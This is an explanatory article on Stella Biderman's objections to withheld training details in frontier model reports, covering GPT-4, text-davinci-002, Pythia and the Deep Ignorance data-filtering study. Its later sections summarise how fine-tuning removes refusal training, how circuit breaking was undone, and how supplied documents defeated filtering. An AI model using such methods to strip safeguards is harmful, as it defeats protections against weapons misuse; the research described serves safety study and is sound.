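# Stella Biderman's criticism of secrecy in frontier model technical reports

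## What did the GPT-4 report leave out, and what did Stella Biderman object to?

Stella Biderman is an AI researcher and the executive director of EleutherAI, a non-profit institute that builds and studies large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since at least 2022 she has publicly objected when AI companies publish results about their models without saying how they built them. Companies usually present such results in a technical report, a document released with a new model, mostly without peer review, that describes how the model performs and sometimes how the company made it. The best-known dispute over such a report began on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page report that contained almost no information about how OpenAI built the model.

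EleutherAI grew out of an earlier OpenAI paper that was much fuller than the GPT-4 report. According to EleutherAI's history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. OpenAI had not released the model, but two months earlier it had published a description detailed enough for volunteers to work from. The group released a large collection of training text, the Pile, at the end of 2020, then the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion, so the group never matched GPT-3's size. In early 2023 it became a non-profit. Biderman, then a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, explained in TechCrunch's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva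 back new AI research nonprofit* that a formal organisation could hire full-time staff and take on longer projects. Leahy left to work on his own projects, and Biderman became executive director and head of research, as The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported.

### What a language-model paper used to disclose

Before 2023, a paper on a new language model normally described the model's architecture, size and training data, how it was trained, and how much computing power the training used.

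Architecture is the layout of the network, including how many layers of computation the text passes through, how wide each layer is, and how the parts connect. Almost every large language model is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, but Transformers vary widely. Size means the number of parameters. Larger models tend to do better, fairly predictably, so a reader who doesn't know a new model's size can't tell whether it improved because its makers had a new idea or because they made it bigger.

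The training data is the text that a model learns from in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it practises predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The data shapes what the model knows and which prejudices it repeats. It also affects how far test scores can be trusted, since it may have included the test questions. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), listed five sources with the number of tokens in each and its share of the training mix. Readers needed the shares to see how much OpenAI used each source, because it did not sample them in proportion to their size. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 410 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens collected, but only 60% of the training examples. Wikipedia made up well under 1% of the collection and 3% of the examples. During training,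 GPT-3 went through Wikipedia more than three times and through less than half of Common Crawl.

Brown and colleagues also reported a mistake. They had tried to remove standard test questions from the training text, but a bug in their filter let some through, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They instead measured the effect of the overlap and published the results.

Computing power, or compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations that training took. It drives the cost and the energy use, and it lets researchers ask whether one method beats another at equal expense. An appendix to the GPT-3 paper gives the totals, but a reader can get there with a pencil. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter per token, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens:

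6 × (175 × 10⁹ parameters) × (300 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

The training method includes the settings for pretraining, such as how much text the model processes between parameter updates, and all later training. The training described in the GPT-3 paper ended with pretraining. Later models usually also go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on examples of good answers, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that a separate model of human preferences scores highly. These later stages can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so a complete account of a model had to cover more in 2023 than in 2020.

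### What OpenAI withheld in 2023

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) states in its section on scope and limitations that it contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction", or training method. In the same sentence, OpenAI attributed the omissions to the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. The version that critics read in March named only the company as author.

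Instead of publishing the details, OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and had outlined some initial ideas for this in the system card, a document on a model's tested risks and safeguards. It also planned to share more technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure. It did not say who these third parties would be, when they would receive the details, or whether the public would learn what they advised.

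In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI told readers a fair amount about what the model could do and which dangers the company had looked for, but almost nothing about how it had built the model. It confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, pretrained on publicly available data and data licensed from others, and then fine-tuned with RLHF. It published many test results, including a pass on a simulated bar exam. It also said that it had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but outsiders could not work out how much compute that was, because OpenAI kept the total secret. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *GPT-4* pointed out that the system card ran to another 60 pages, which OpenAI also reproduced inside the report. The card described how OpenAI had given the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, early access to test for power-seeking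 behaviour.

| | GPT-3, from Brown and colleagues | GPT-4, from Achiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | GPT-2's Transformer with a stated change; 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, with 96 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) | A Transformer |
| Size | 175 billion parameters, plus seven smaller models for comparison | Withheld |
| Training data | Five sources, with token counts and shares of the mix; an appendix on filtering | Public and licensed data; no sources, amounts or shares |
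| Computing power | Totals in an appendix | Withheld |
| Hardware | V100 chips on a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training method | 300 billion tokens, 3.2 million per batch, learning rate 0.00006 | Pretraining, then RLHF; no settings |

The left-hand column makes GPT-3 look slightly more open than it was. Brown and colleagues described two of their five sources, Books1 and Books2, only as collections of books from the internet, and Gizmodo observed when GPT-4 was released that the older paper had also been vague on specifics. GPT-3 was also a closed model, meaning that outsiders couldn't download it and could use it only through the company's own product or its API, an interface for sending text to a model on the company's servers and getting the output back. Still, somebody with enough money and computers could have built something very like GPT-3 from the 2020 paper, whereas the 2023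 paper doesn't give enough information to build GPT-4.

OpenAI did not fill the gaps in the following year. In *OpenAI*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models assesses, indicator by indicator, what the company had disclosed about GPT-4 by May 2024. For one indicator, the assessors cite that same sentence from the report as their reason for finding no information, and they note no new disclosure. They did give OpenAI the point for explaining how it curated its data.

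### The reaction, and Biderman's part in it

Complaints started the same day. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, posted a thread that went viral, partly because he was among the first to highlight the sentence on scope. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that training data carries biases into a model, and that people need to know those biases to decide where they should not use it. OpenAI had used Reddit upvotes to choose web pages for GPT-2's training data, and Schmidt easily found awful material in an open recreation of that collection. Outsiders could not inspect GPT-4's training data in this way.

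Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, said in Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She also wanted figures for the emissions from training and the hours worked by human annotators. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, said in VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research* that companies have every right to stop competitors from copying them. But he objected that a long paper with benchmark scores and no means of checking them was "masquerading as research", and he expected start-ups to take it as a precedent. Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI and co-written the GPT-3 paper, asked in *Import AI 321* (2023) how much data and how much compute had gone into GPT-4, and answered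 both questions with "We don't know." Nature's news report, *GPT-4 is here* (2023), described many scientists as excited by the model and frustrated by the secrecy around its engineering.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, defended the decision that week, mainly on grounds of competition, as Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, reported, while Schmidt suspected that the fear of copyright suits played a part. Sutskever was answering the critics in general. No preserved copy of Biderman's own posts from that week has come to light, and Vice, VentureBeat and Fortune did not quote her, so her position has to come from statements on other dates:

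- **2022.** Biderman was already in dispute with OpenAI's practice over the text-davinci models, successors to GPT-3 that researchers could query through the API without a full account of how OpenAI had trained them.
- **Early March 2023.** Days before GPT-4 came out she announced the new institute on Reddit under her user name, StellaAthena. As access to language models had grown, she wrote, EleutherAI's research had shifted towards interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment, ethics and evaluation.
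- **Late 2023.** She submitted a written statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer held for the US Senate. It is the fullest version of her case.
- **January 2024.** On LessWrong, StellaAthena, in *All of StellaAthena's Comments + Replies*, hoped that the US government would use "coercive force" on the companies. Early access for evaluators, access to base models (models as they stand after pretraining) and access to training data all struck her as "no-brainers" for a regulator.
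- **January 2025.** Mozilla Foundation's *Stella Biderman*, her profile page, lists a paper by Mozilla and EleutherAI on how to create open training datasets, drawn from the advice of 30 specialists.
- **August 2025.** Biderman publicised a joint experiment with the UK's AI Security Institute on keeping knowledge of bioweapons out of a model by keeping it out of the training data. Fortune, whose reporter had interviewed her, ran the story under a line about one author calling out tech giants for keeping such work under wraps.

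Biderman says on her Bluesky profile that her job is to make sure OpenAI and its peers "aren't the only people who are able to study large scale AI systems".

Biderman's Senate statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, criticizes a trend across the industry and never mentions GPT-4. Her main example is Google, which developed Minerva, a language model for mathematics, in June 2022 and then did not allow mathematicians to use it. When Biderman told a workshop of the US National Academies that EleutherAI was reproducing the model, a dozen academics came up to thank her.

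Minerva and GPT-3 are both models that a company refused to release, and EleutherAI's original grievance was about GPT-3. Withholding a model's architecture, size, data, compute or training method is a separate matter, usually called non-disclosure. OpenAI documented GPT-3 well but kept the model, while other companies publish open weights (the learned parameters, which anyone can download) and say little about the data behind them. Biderman explicitly includes companies that release their finished models in her criticism of a world "heavily trending towards non-disclosure of essential training details". EleutherAI holds itself to a stricter standard. It released its Pythia models in 2023 with checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, and with the order in which the models were trained on their data.

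She also told the senators that the richest companies had made a "financial decision" to stop sharing research, and that companies censor research into the limits of their models and regularly suspend the accounts of people who attempt it. Her evidence for the last two claims is thin, consisting of a link to a Reuters story about Google's oversight of its own researchers, which concerns censorship but not suspended accounts.

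Her argument about training data is stronger, because she could point to EleutherAI's own models. Anyone can search the text they were trained on, so writers can check whether it includes their work, and researchers can look for biases in it or check whether a surprising answer is new or copied. For closed models, she wrote, "These things are not possible". She named two open questions that researchers cannot study without the data: what makes a model more likely to reproduce long passages of its training text, and whether a model can work out scientific facts that the text never states.

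## What can scientists not find out about an undocumented model?

In the first case Biderman raised, in 2022, OpenAI had described a training method in detail, but the model in question turned out not to use it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), better known as the InstructGPT paper, explained how OpenAI taught GPT-3 to do what users ask instead of merely continuing their text. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by contractors, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, contractors compared the model's outputs, OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to score higher on the reward model. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred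 times larger.

Researchers outside OpenAI wanted to know how the kind of training used for InstructGPT affects a model. They couldn't download InstructGPT, so they studied what seemed to be the same kind of model on OpenAI's API, particularly text-davinci-002. In October 2022 an OpenAI employee said the company had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. Biderman told language researchers to stop using such models until OpenAI documented them.

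### A wrong explanation for mode collapse

The news did not spread widely. In November 2022 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, had to publish a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The original essay, which had "due to RLHF" in its title, described how text-davinci-002 would settle very confidently on one output where a reader would expect variety, a behavior known as mode collapse.

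RLHF looked like a good explanation for why text-davinci-002 had lost a lot of variety, because reinforcement learning tends to destroy variety. Suppose that half the documents in a training collection continue a sentence one way and half another way. In pretraining, a model does best by giving each continuation a probability of one half, because the training penalises misplaced confidence. In reinforcement learning, if nothing else constrains it, the model does best by always producing whichever continuation the reward model scores higher, even when the difference is tiny.

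The writer had discussed the model's oddities with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had pointed out that it was not an RLHF model. In the correction, the writer kept most of the essay and advised readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentioned RLHF. This worked for the observations, since the model did behave as the essay described. But the writer had also attributed that behavior to RLHF, and there was no longer any evidence for that explanation.

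Soon afterwards OpenAI published a web page titled "Model index for researchers". *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on summarisation, repeats its contents. OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 with a method it named FeedME, supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. It used reward models and PPO for the next model, text-davinci-003, which came out on 28 November 2022 according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* The index also revealed that text-davinci-002 belonged to a newer series, GPT-3.5, a name OpenAI had not used in public before. So anyone who had compared text-davinci-002 with the original GPT-3 to see what instruction training does had also been comparing two different underlying models.

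Even the index did not settle what had caused the mode collapse. A commenter on the correction had asked Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the company's announcement of InstructGPT, which models had produced the top-rated outputs. Leike answered, "A mix of previously trained models." If OpenAI had trained some of those with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned mode collapse by imitating their outputs, which would make RLHF an indirect cause. Another commenter proposed running GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on the same tasks to see where the variety disappeared. But as the discussion brought out, nobody outside OpenAI knew enough about the data behind these models, so a proper experiment would require training new models on known data.

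### Did OpenAI lie?

Biderman later accused OpenAI of lying about the matter. Most of the evidence for that charge is in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's announcement of 27 January 2022. In the main text, the company explained that it used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3 and that the resulting InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. Careful readers concluded that the default API models were RLHF models, and they believed this for most of the year. Individual OpenAI researchers corrected some of them, but the company did little to correct the impression until it published the index.

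One could reply on OpenAI's behalf that it never said text-davinci-002 was the model from the paper. A footnote to the same announcement says the deployed models use "a similar but slightly different training method", which the company would describe in a forthcoming publication. The LessWrong writer found this footnote only while preparing the correction.

The footnote makes "lying" hard to sustain, because a company that wanted to deceive researchers about its training method would hardly have printed a warning that the method was different. But "slightly" was a poor description of the difference. FeedME lacks the reward model and reinforcement learning that distinguish RLHF from ordinary fine-tuning, though FeedME and RLHF both push a model towards outputs that people rate highly. "Misleading" seems about right, and one accurate sentence in the main text would have prevented the confusion.

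The text-davinci-002 case gives Biderman's argument limited support. The researchers who drew wrong conclusions about the model lacked one fact about its training method. She also argues more broadly that science needs the training data, and the evidence for that comes from other sources.

### What only the training data can settle

Scientists cannot find out whether an undocumented model's surprising answer is new or copied from its training text. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) gives the example of chess. People were surprised that ChatGPT could play, though badly. If its training text contained a lot of chess games, they had discovered only that the internet contains chess games and that a language model can predict a plausible next move.

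Outsiders can sometimes identify a closed model's training data by getting the model to reproduce it. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports in a footnote that Jurassic-1, a closed model, was trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's own dataset. The researchers discovered this by extracting passages of the Pile through the model's API, and Jurassic-1's developers then confirmed it privately. This method can show that a passage was very probably in the training data, but it can't show that a passage was absent, because a model may not recite text it was trained on.

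The same uncertainty affects test scores. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions, often with their answers, were in the training text. In a hypothetical example, 200 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the training text, and the model correctly answers 95% of those and 60% of the other 800.

(200 × 0.95) + (800 × 0.60) = 190 + 480 = 670 correct answers, or 67%

Users will mostly ask new questions, so the 60% is the score that matters to them. An outsider sees only the 67% and can't calculate the 60% from it, because too many combinations give the same total. A model that had seen half the questions, and got 90% of those and 44% of the rest right, would also score 67%. So would a model that had seen none of them and got 67% right. Rankings can mislead too, because a rival that had seen none of the questions and scored 64% would rank below the first model in the table, although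 it is better at questions neither has seen.

A developer can measure how much its training data overlaps with a test because it has the data. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 and also gave readers some information about contamination in GPT-4. Rogers points out that the company did not treat all the tests alike. It left out BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, because of contamination, but it reported GPT-4's results on the GRE writing exam for graduate-school applicants, which was 100% contaminated. Readers know this only because OpenAI disclosed it, which deserves some credit. But without the data, they can't check the figures or try a stricter definition of overlap, such as one that counts paraphrases or translations of test questions.

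Researchers can get round this by writing new questions, but Rogers argues that this fix is expensive and doesn't last, because anyone who tests a closed model must send the questions to the company that trains it. On 1 March 2023, OpenAI changed its API policy so that it would no longer train on customers' submissions by default. That partly answers the objection, though not for earlier submissions. ChatGPT still kept users' conversations by default when Rogers wrote, so one person who pasted a benchmark into it could spoil the benchmark for everybody.

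Comparing scores from different papers is even harder. Suppose a university group changes the design of a model and reports a better score than GPT-4's. Without knowing GPT-4's size, data and training settings, the group can't tell whether the change explains the better score, or even whether OpenAI had already made the same change. Rogers concludes that GPT-4 can serve as a kind of upper bound, showing what performance is possible, but is useless as a baseline, the model against which researchers measure an improvement. Rogers therefore proposed a rule to reviewers: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." This is milder than Biderman's 2022 advice, because it still lets researchers use closed models and only forbids others from requiring it.

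Full disclosure of the data would not be enough here, because scores also depend on how people run the test and which version of the model they use. EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs the same tests on different models in the same way. Biderman's group used it for every evaluation of its own models and the ones it compared them with, instead of copying scores from earlier papers, and released the raw results. She and 29 co-authors later described what they had learned about such work in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024).

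No program can help scientists study a model that is no longer available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing computer code. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counts 96 computer-science papers that mention Codex in their abstracts, which is probably an undercount of the papers that used it. After protests, OpenAI offered researchers continued access, by application and for a limited time. If researchers repeat one of those experiments on a newer model and get a different result, they cannot tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

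### Pythia

In April 2023, the month after GPT-4 came out, Biderman and her colleagues published Pythia, a group of 16 language models for which outsiders could answer such questions. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate passages removed. Models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, roughly as much as GPT-3. Each model has 154 checkpoints, one from before training began, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every thousandth step after that. A researcher can load any checkpoint and look up exactly which text the model had been trained on by then.

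The team used this to test whether a model memorises more of the text it is trained on late, as several of them expected, since it has had less time to process it. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages turned up at a steady rate throughout training, as if at random, so a developer can't keep private text from leaking simply by moving it to the beginning or the end. No one outside OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4, because it requires both the training text and its order.

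Another experiment tested whether changing pronouns in the training text would reduce gender stereotyping. The researchers took models of four sizes (70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and repeated the last 7% of their training, or 21 billion tokens. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. All four models became less stereotyped on WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model connects with which occupation. The largest model chose the pronoun that goes against the stereotype more often than the one that fits it. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

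Since only the pronouns differed between the two runs, the pronouns must have caused the change. The mode-collapse essay could not draw this kind of conclusion about text-davinci-002, because the method, the data and the underlying model might all have differed. The measurements are less reliable than the experimental design, since the tests were not made for this kind of model. On a second test, CrowS-Pairs, the scores varied so much during training that the researchers could not tell whether the bias was fluctuating or the test was unreliable.

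Size is the bigger problem. The largest Pythia model is about a fifteenth the size of GPT-3, and some effects show up only in larger models. For example, after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about things that came up often in their training text. Smaller models mostly showed no such pattern. EleutherAI would have missed this effect if it had stopped at 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's largest model has 12 billion, so nobody can tell from Pythia what else appears above that size.

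### When a closed model is good enough

Taken literally, Biderman's 2022 advice would have scientists avoid undocumented models entirely. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) go through researchers' uses of language models and ask which of them a closed model can serve. One of the ten authors works at EleutherAI, so the paper is not an entirely independent check on Biderman's position, but its conclusions differ from hers.

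| What the researcher wants | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| To show that some system can do a thing | Yes | Yes |
| To get solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| To measure how a model behaves | Only in principle | Yes |
| To compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| To explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| To explain it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

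The top two rows are exceptions to Biderman's rule. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing what the model was trained on. Likewise, one harmful answer from a commercial chatbot proves that the chatbot can give harmful answers. Michaelov and colleagues add that anyone who studies how AI affects the public should generally study the products the public uses. Rogers, who is otherwise strict, also calls independent analysis of commercial systems necessary. The observations in the mode-collapse essay are also an exception. A boycott would have spared its author an embarrassing correction, but it would also have kept the author from noticing how oddly a widely used model behaved.

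Companies change their models, sometimes without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A chatbot may also include hidden instructions, filters, web search and a calculator in addition to its language model, and an outsider can't tell which part is responsible for a good answer.

Researchers also generally can't see all the probabilities a closed model assigns to possible next words. Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model grasps the situation, a researcher could compare the probability it assigns to "leaves", which are unusual but would work, with the probability it assigns to "water", which wouldn't. A chatbot's reply contains only the words it picked, and asking it for the probabilities doesn't help, since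 a language model can't look up its own. Researchers could get these probabilities from the original GPT-3 through the API, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that provides them in full.

Most of these obstacles come from a lack of access to the model. Even if OpenAI published every detail of how it trained a model, researchers still couldn't hold the model fixed or see its probabilities. The documentation Biderman demands would have cleared up the confusion about text-davinci-002, but reproducing the Codex papers required the model itself.

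Open weights solve that problem, and the table gives them an unqualified "yes" for measuring and comparing models. However, the paper's discussion adds that an unknown overlap between training text and test questions can seriously distort the results, and it advises researchers to choose models with published data, such as Pythia, where they can. In the invented example above, a researcher who had the weights but not the data could rerun the test and get 67% every time, but she still could not tell how many of the questions were in the training text.

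## Does withholding details make AI safer, or does it block outside safety research?

Keeping training details secret might be worth the losses to science if it made AI less dangerous. OpenAI gave safety as one of its two reasons for leaving details out of the GPT-4 report, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, defended the omissions in two interviews that week. He was answering critics in general, and Biderman's name appears in neither article.

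### The labs' case

Sutskever said OpenAI withheld details about GPT-4 more because of competition than safety. An hour after the model was announced, he told MIT Technology Review that he couldn't comment on how much bigger it was, adding "It's pretty competitive out there" (*GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won’t say why*, 2023). The next day he told James Vincent of The Verge that nearly everyone at OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for a very long time and that many companies wanted to build the same thing (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, 2023). He called safety "not yet as salient a reason" but expected that to change, because models were becoming more potent and at some point it would be easy to cause a great deal of harm with one.

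OpenAI promised when it was founded in 2015 to collaborate freely with others. When Vincent asked why it had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said OpenAI expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do any intellectual task a human can, and that open-sourcing something so powerful would be a bad idea. He predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

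His argument doesn't depend on GPT-4 itself being dangerous. A company can't take back a published method, and rivals who know how to build this year's model are closer to building next year's.

Several readers on LessWrong welcomed the concealment because published methods speed up rivals. One of them explained that developers choose many training settings by experimenting on small models and extrapolating to the large one. If they extrapolate badly, they can waste a training run 10,000 times bigger. The reader thought a knowledgeable person could guess from the GPT-4 report which published techniques OpenAI had started from, but that a company not already competing would hardly risk a billion dollars on a guess. If OpenAI had published its exact formulas, and especially its failed experiments, it might have given another competitor a head start of months or years. Jakub Pachocki, one of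 GPT-4's developers, similarly told MIT Technology Review that the basic formula had hardly changed for years, but that the work was "still like building a spaceship", with many small parts to get right.

Nobody has measured how much time was gained by withholding the details. Even some readers who approved of the secrecy expected the details to leak within about three months. Secrecy also protects a company's profits, so outsiders can't tell from the secrecy alone whether the motive is safety or profit.

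### Biderman's reply

In her statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum later that year, Biderman titled one section "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden". She wrote that the safety filters on popular commercial models are much better at making models look safe than at making them safe. Users easily subvert the filters, she said, and the filters often only patch over a deeper problem. She linked to a news story about how OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, added "black" or "female" to some users' prompts.

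She also complained about products sold as "AI safety", such as programs marketed as able to detect AI-written text. Experts knew that these were unreliable, but researchers have trouble convincing anybody else when they can't examine a private tool. She didn't think audits were enough if the companies approved the auditors. William Falcon of Lightning AI had made a related point to VentureBeat in March, asking how ethical researchers could suggest a fix when GPT-4 went wrong, as he was sure it would.

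Not all of her examples support publishing training details. Anyone with access to a chatbot can show that its safety filter fails by getting past it, without knowing what data the company used. The weakness of safety filters also complicates the case for openness, because people who download a model's weights can remove its safety training by further fine-tuning, and no company can monitor them. EleutherAI has since acknowledged that refusal training and input filters are plausibly effective only when users reach a model through an interface that the developer monitors.

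### Weights, methods and data

Part of the dispute comes from the word "open-source". Vincent asked Sutskever about sharing research, and Sutskever replied by talking about open-sourcing AI. A company can publish its method without its data, or release a model's weights with hardly any information about its method or data, and these choices carry different dangers.

The safety argument for withholding is strongest for model weights. Anyone who has a dangerous model's weights can use the model if they can pay for the computers to run it, and the developer can't recall it. EleutherAI took the opposite approach with its early models. It argued that its planned release of a large model like GPT-3 would be good for society on balance because it would allow more safety research. That judgment was about a particular model and doesn't automatically apply to a much more capable one.

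A training method is of little use to a lone criminal, who can't afford to train a frontier model. It helps well-funded companies and governments, so the case for withholding it depends on the LessWrong readers' argument about the race. That argument is reasonable for the formulas that make a huge training run succeed, but much weaker for methods meant to make models safer, because the public should want rivals to copy those.

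Sutskever hardly made a safety argument for withholding data. He told Vincent that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Publishing certain data, such as a sorted collection of papers on making pathogens, could be dangerous. But a description of the data would help an attacker far less than the data itself, and it also has safety uses. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told The Verge that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. He wanted to know what was missing from GPT-4's training for the same reason.

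Sutskever thought the danger lay mostly in future models. In April 2023 he told an audience at Stanford that open-source AI prevents its builders from concentrating power, but that open-sourcing the very powerful models to come would be irresponsible. He said current capabilities were not that high, according to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023).

His prediction about what everyone would soon find obvious did not hold even at OpenAI. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness with its technology, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported. That August OpenAI released an open-weights model. It said in the model card that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, with filters it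 had already used for GPT-4o. It did not explain how the filters worked, how much they removed, or what difference they made. OpenAI thus withheld details of a safety measure while releasing the weights, even though the safety argument is a much better reason to withhold weights.

### Deep Ignorance

The same month, Biderman and nine colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), an experiment on that kind of filter. The paper starts from the idea that a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb still contains the knowledge, and a determined user may get it out. If the model never learned how to make a bomb, it won't be much help even if it never refuses.

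They tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons, using stand-ins for the dangerous material so that they could publish their work. Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on background knowledge needed for such a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and then 50 billion in a final stage. Some models got the full text and others got filtered versions, with all other settings the same, so the researchers could attribute differences between the models to the filtering.

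The filter began with a list of about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside discussions of the topic. It flagged any document containing at least two of them, roughly a tenth of the collection. In the simpler version the researchers threw all of these documents away. In the other version, a small language model trained to recognise risky papers gave the flagged documents a second look, which saved some harmless ones. The team combed through more than 400 million documents in this way and added less than 1% to the total computing power. By the same rule of thumb that gives GPT-3's training compute, each full run took about

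6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ parameters) × (550 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

which puts the filtering below 2.3 × 10²⁰. Developers of larger models should find it relatively cheaper still. The cost of filtering grows with the amount of text, while the cost of training grows with the text multiplied by the number of parameters. With the same text and filter, a model ten times larger would cut the filter's share of the bill to about a tenth.

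The best combination used the simple filter for pretraining and the two-step filter for the final stage. It lowered WMDP-Bio scores almost to the level of random guessing, with no notable loss on tests of general ability. Using the simple filter throughout lowered the WMDP-Bio score a little further but slightly hurt the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the team said they were surprised that removing a tenth of the data did so little harm.

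They then attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of biorisk papers for up to 10,000 steps. The papers came from the same collection as the test questions. The models got better at the test but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to deal with a forbidden topic, did much worse. A small amount of fine-tuning undid it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke the existing safeguards, though it didn't help the filtered models gain any biorisk knowledge.

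Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model the missing information. They wrote new questions from the abstracts of biorisk papers and supplied each abstract with its question. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, which is a weakness if a model can search the web. Circuit breaking worked better against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

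Multiple-choice questions are also a crude measure of whether someone could make a weapon. A reader on LessWrong asked whether a smarter model might work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics, in which case a developer could stop it only by making it worse at reasoning. Results from a model with only 6.9 billion parameters can't settle that question.

Biderman told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that OpenAI and Anthropic "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it", and called the labs "incredibly secretive". She was also angry that, as she described it, OpenAI likes to tell a story that its data is "unfathomably large" and nobody could know what is in it. That is her paraphrase, and the article includes no response from OpenAI. The experiment is still good evidence against that claim, whoever makes it. The team found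 documents on one topic among hundreds of millions at little cost, and OpenAI must have been able to do something similar to run its own filter. Finding everything a dataset contains on every topic would be much harder.

### What the labs have said about filtering

Five days after Biderman's remarks appeared, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on what remained. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, while the models kept their useful abilities. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a drop of that size would take a model from 55% (30 points above guessing) to 45% (20 points above).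 The effect is real, but it falls far short of the near-total ignorance that EleutherAI reported on its test.

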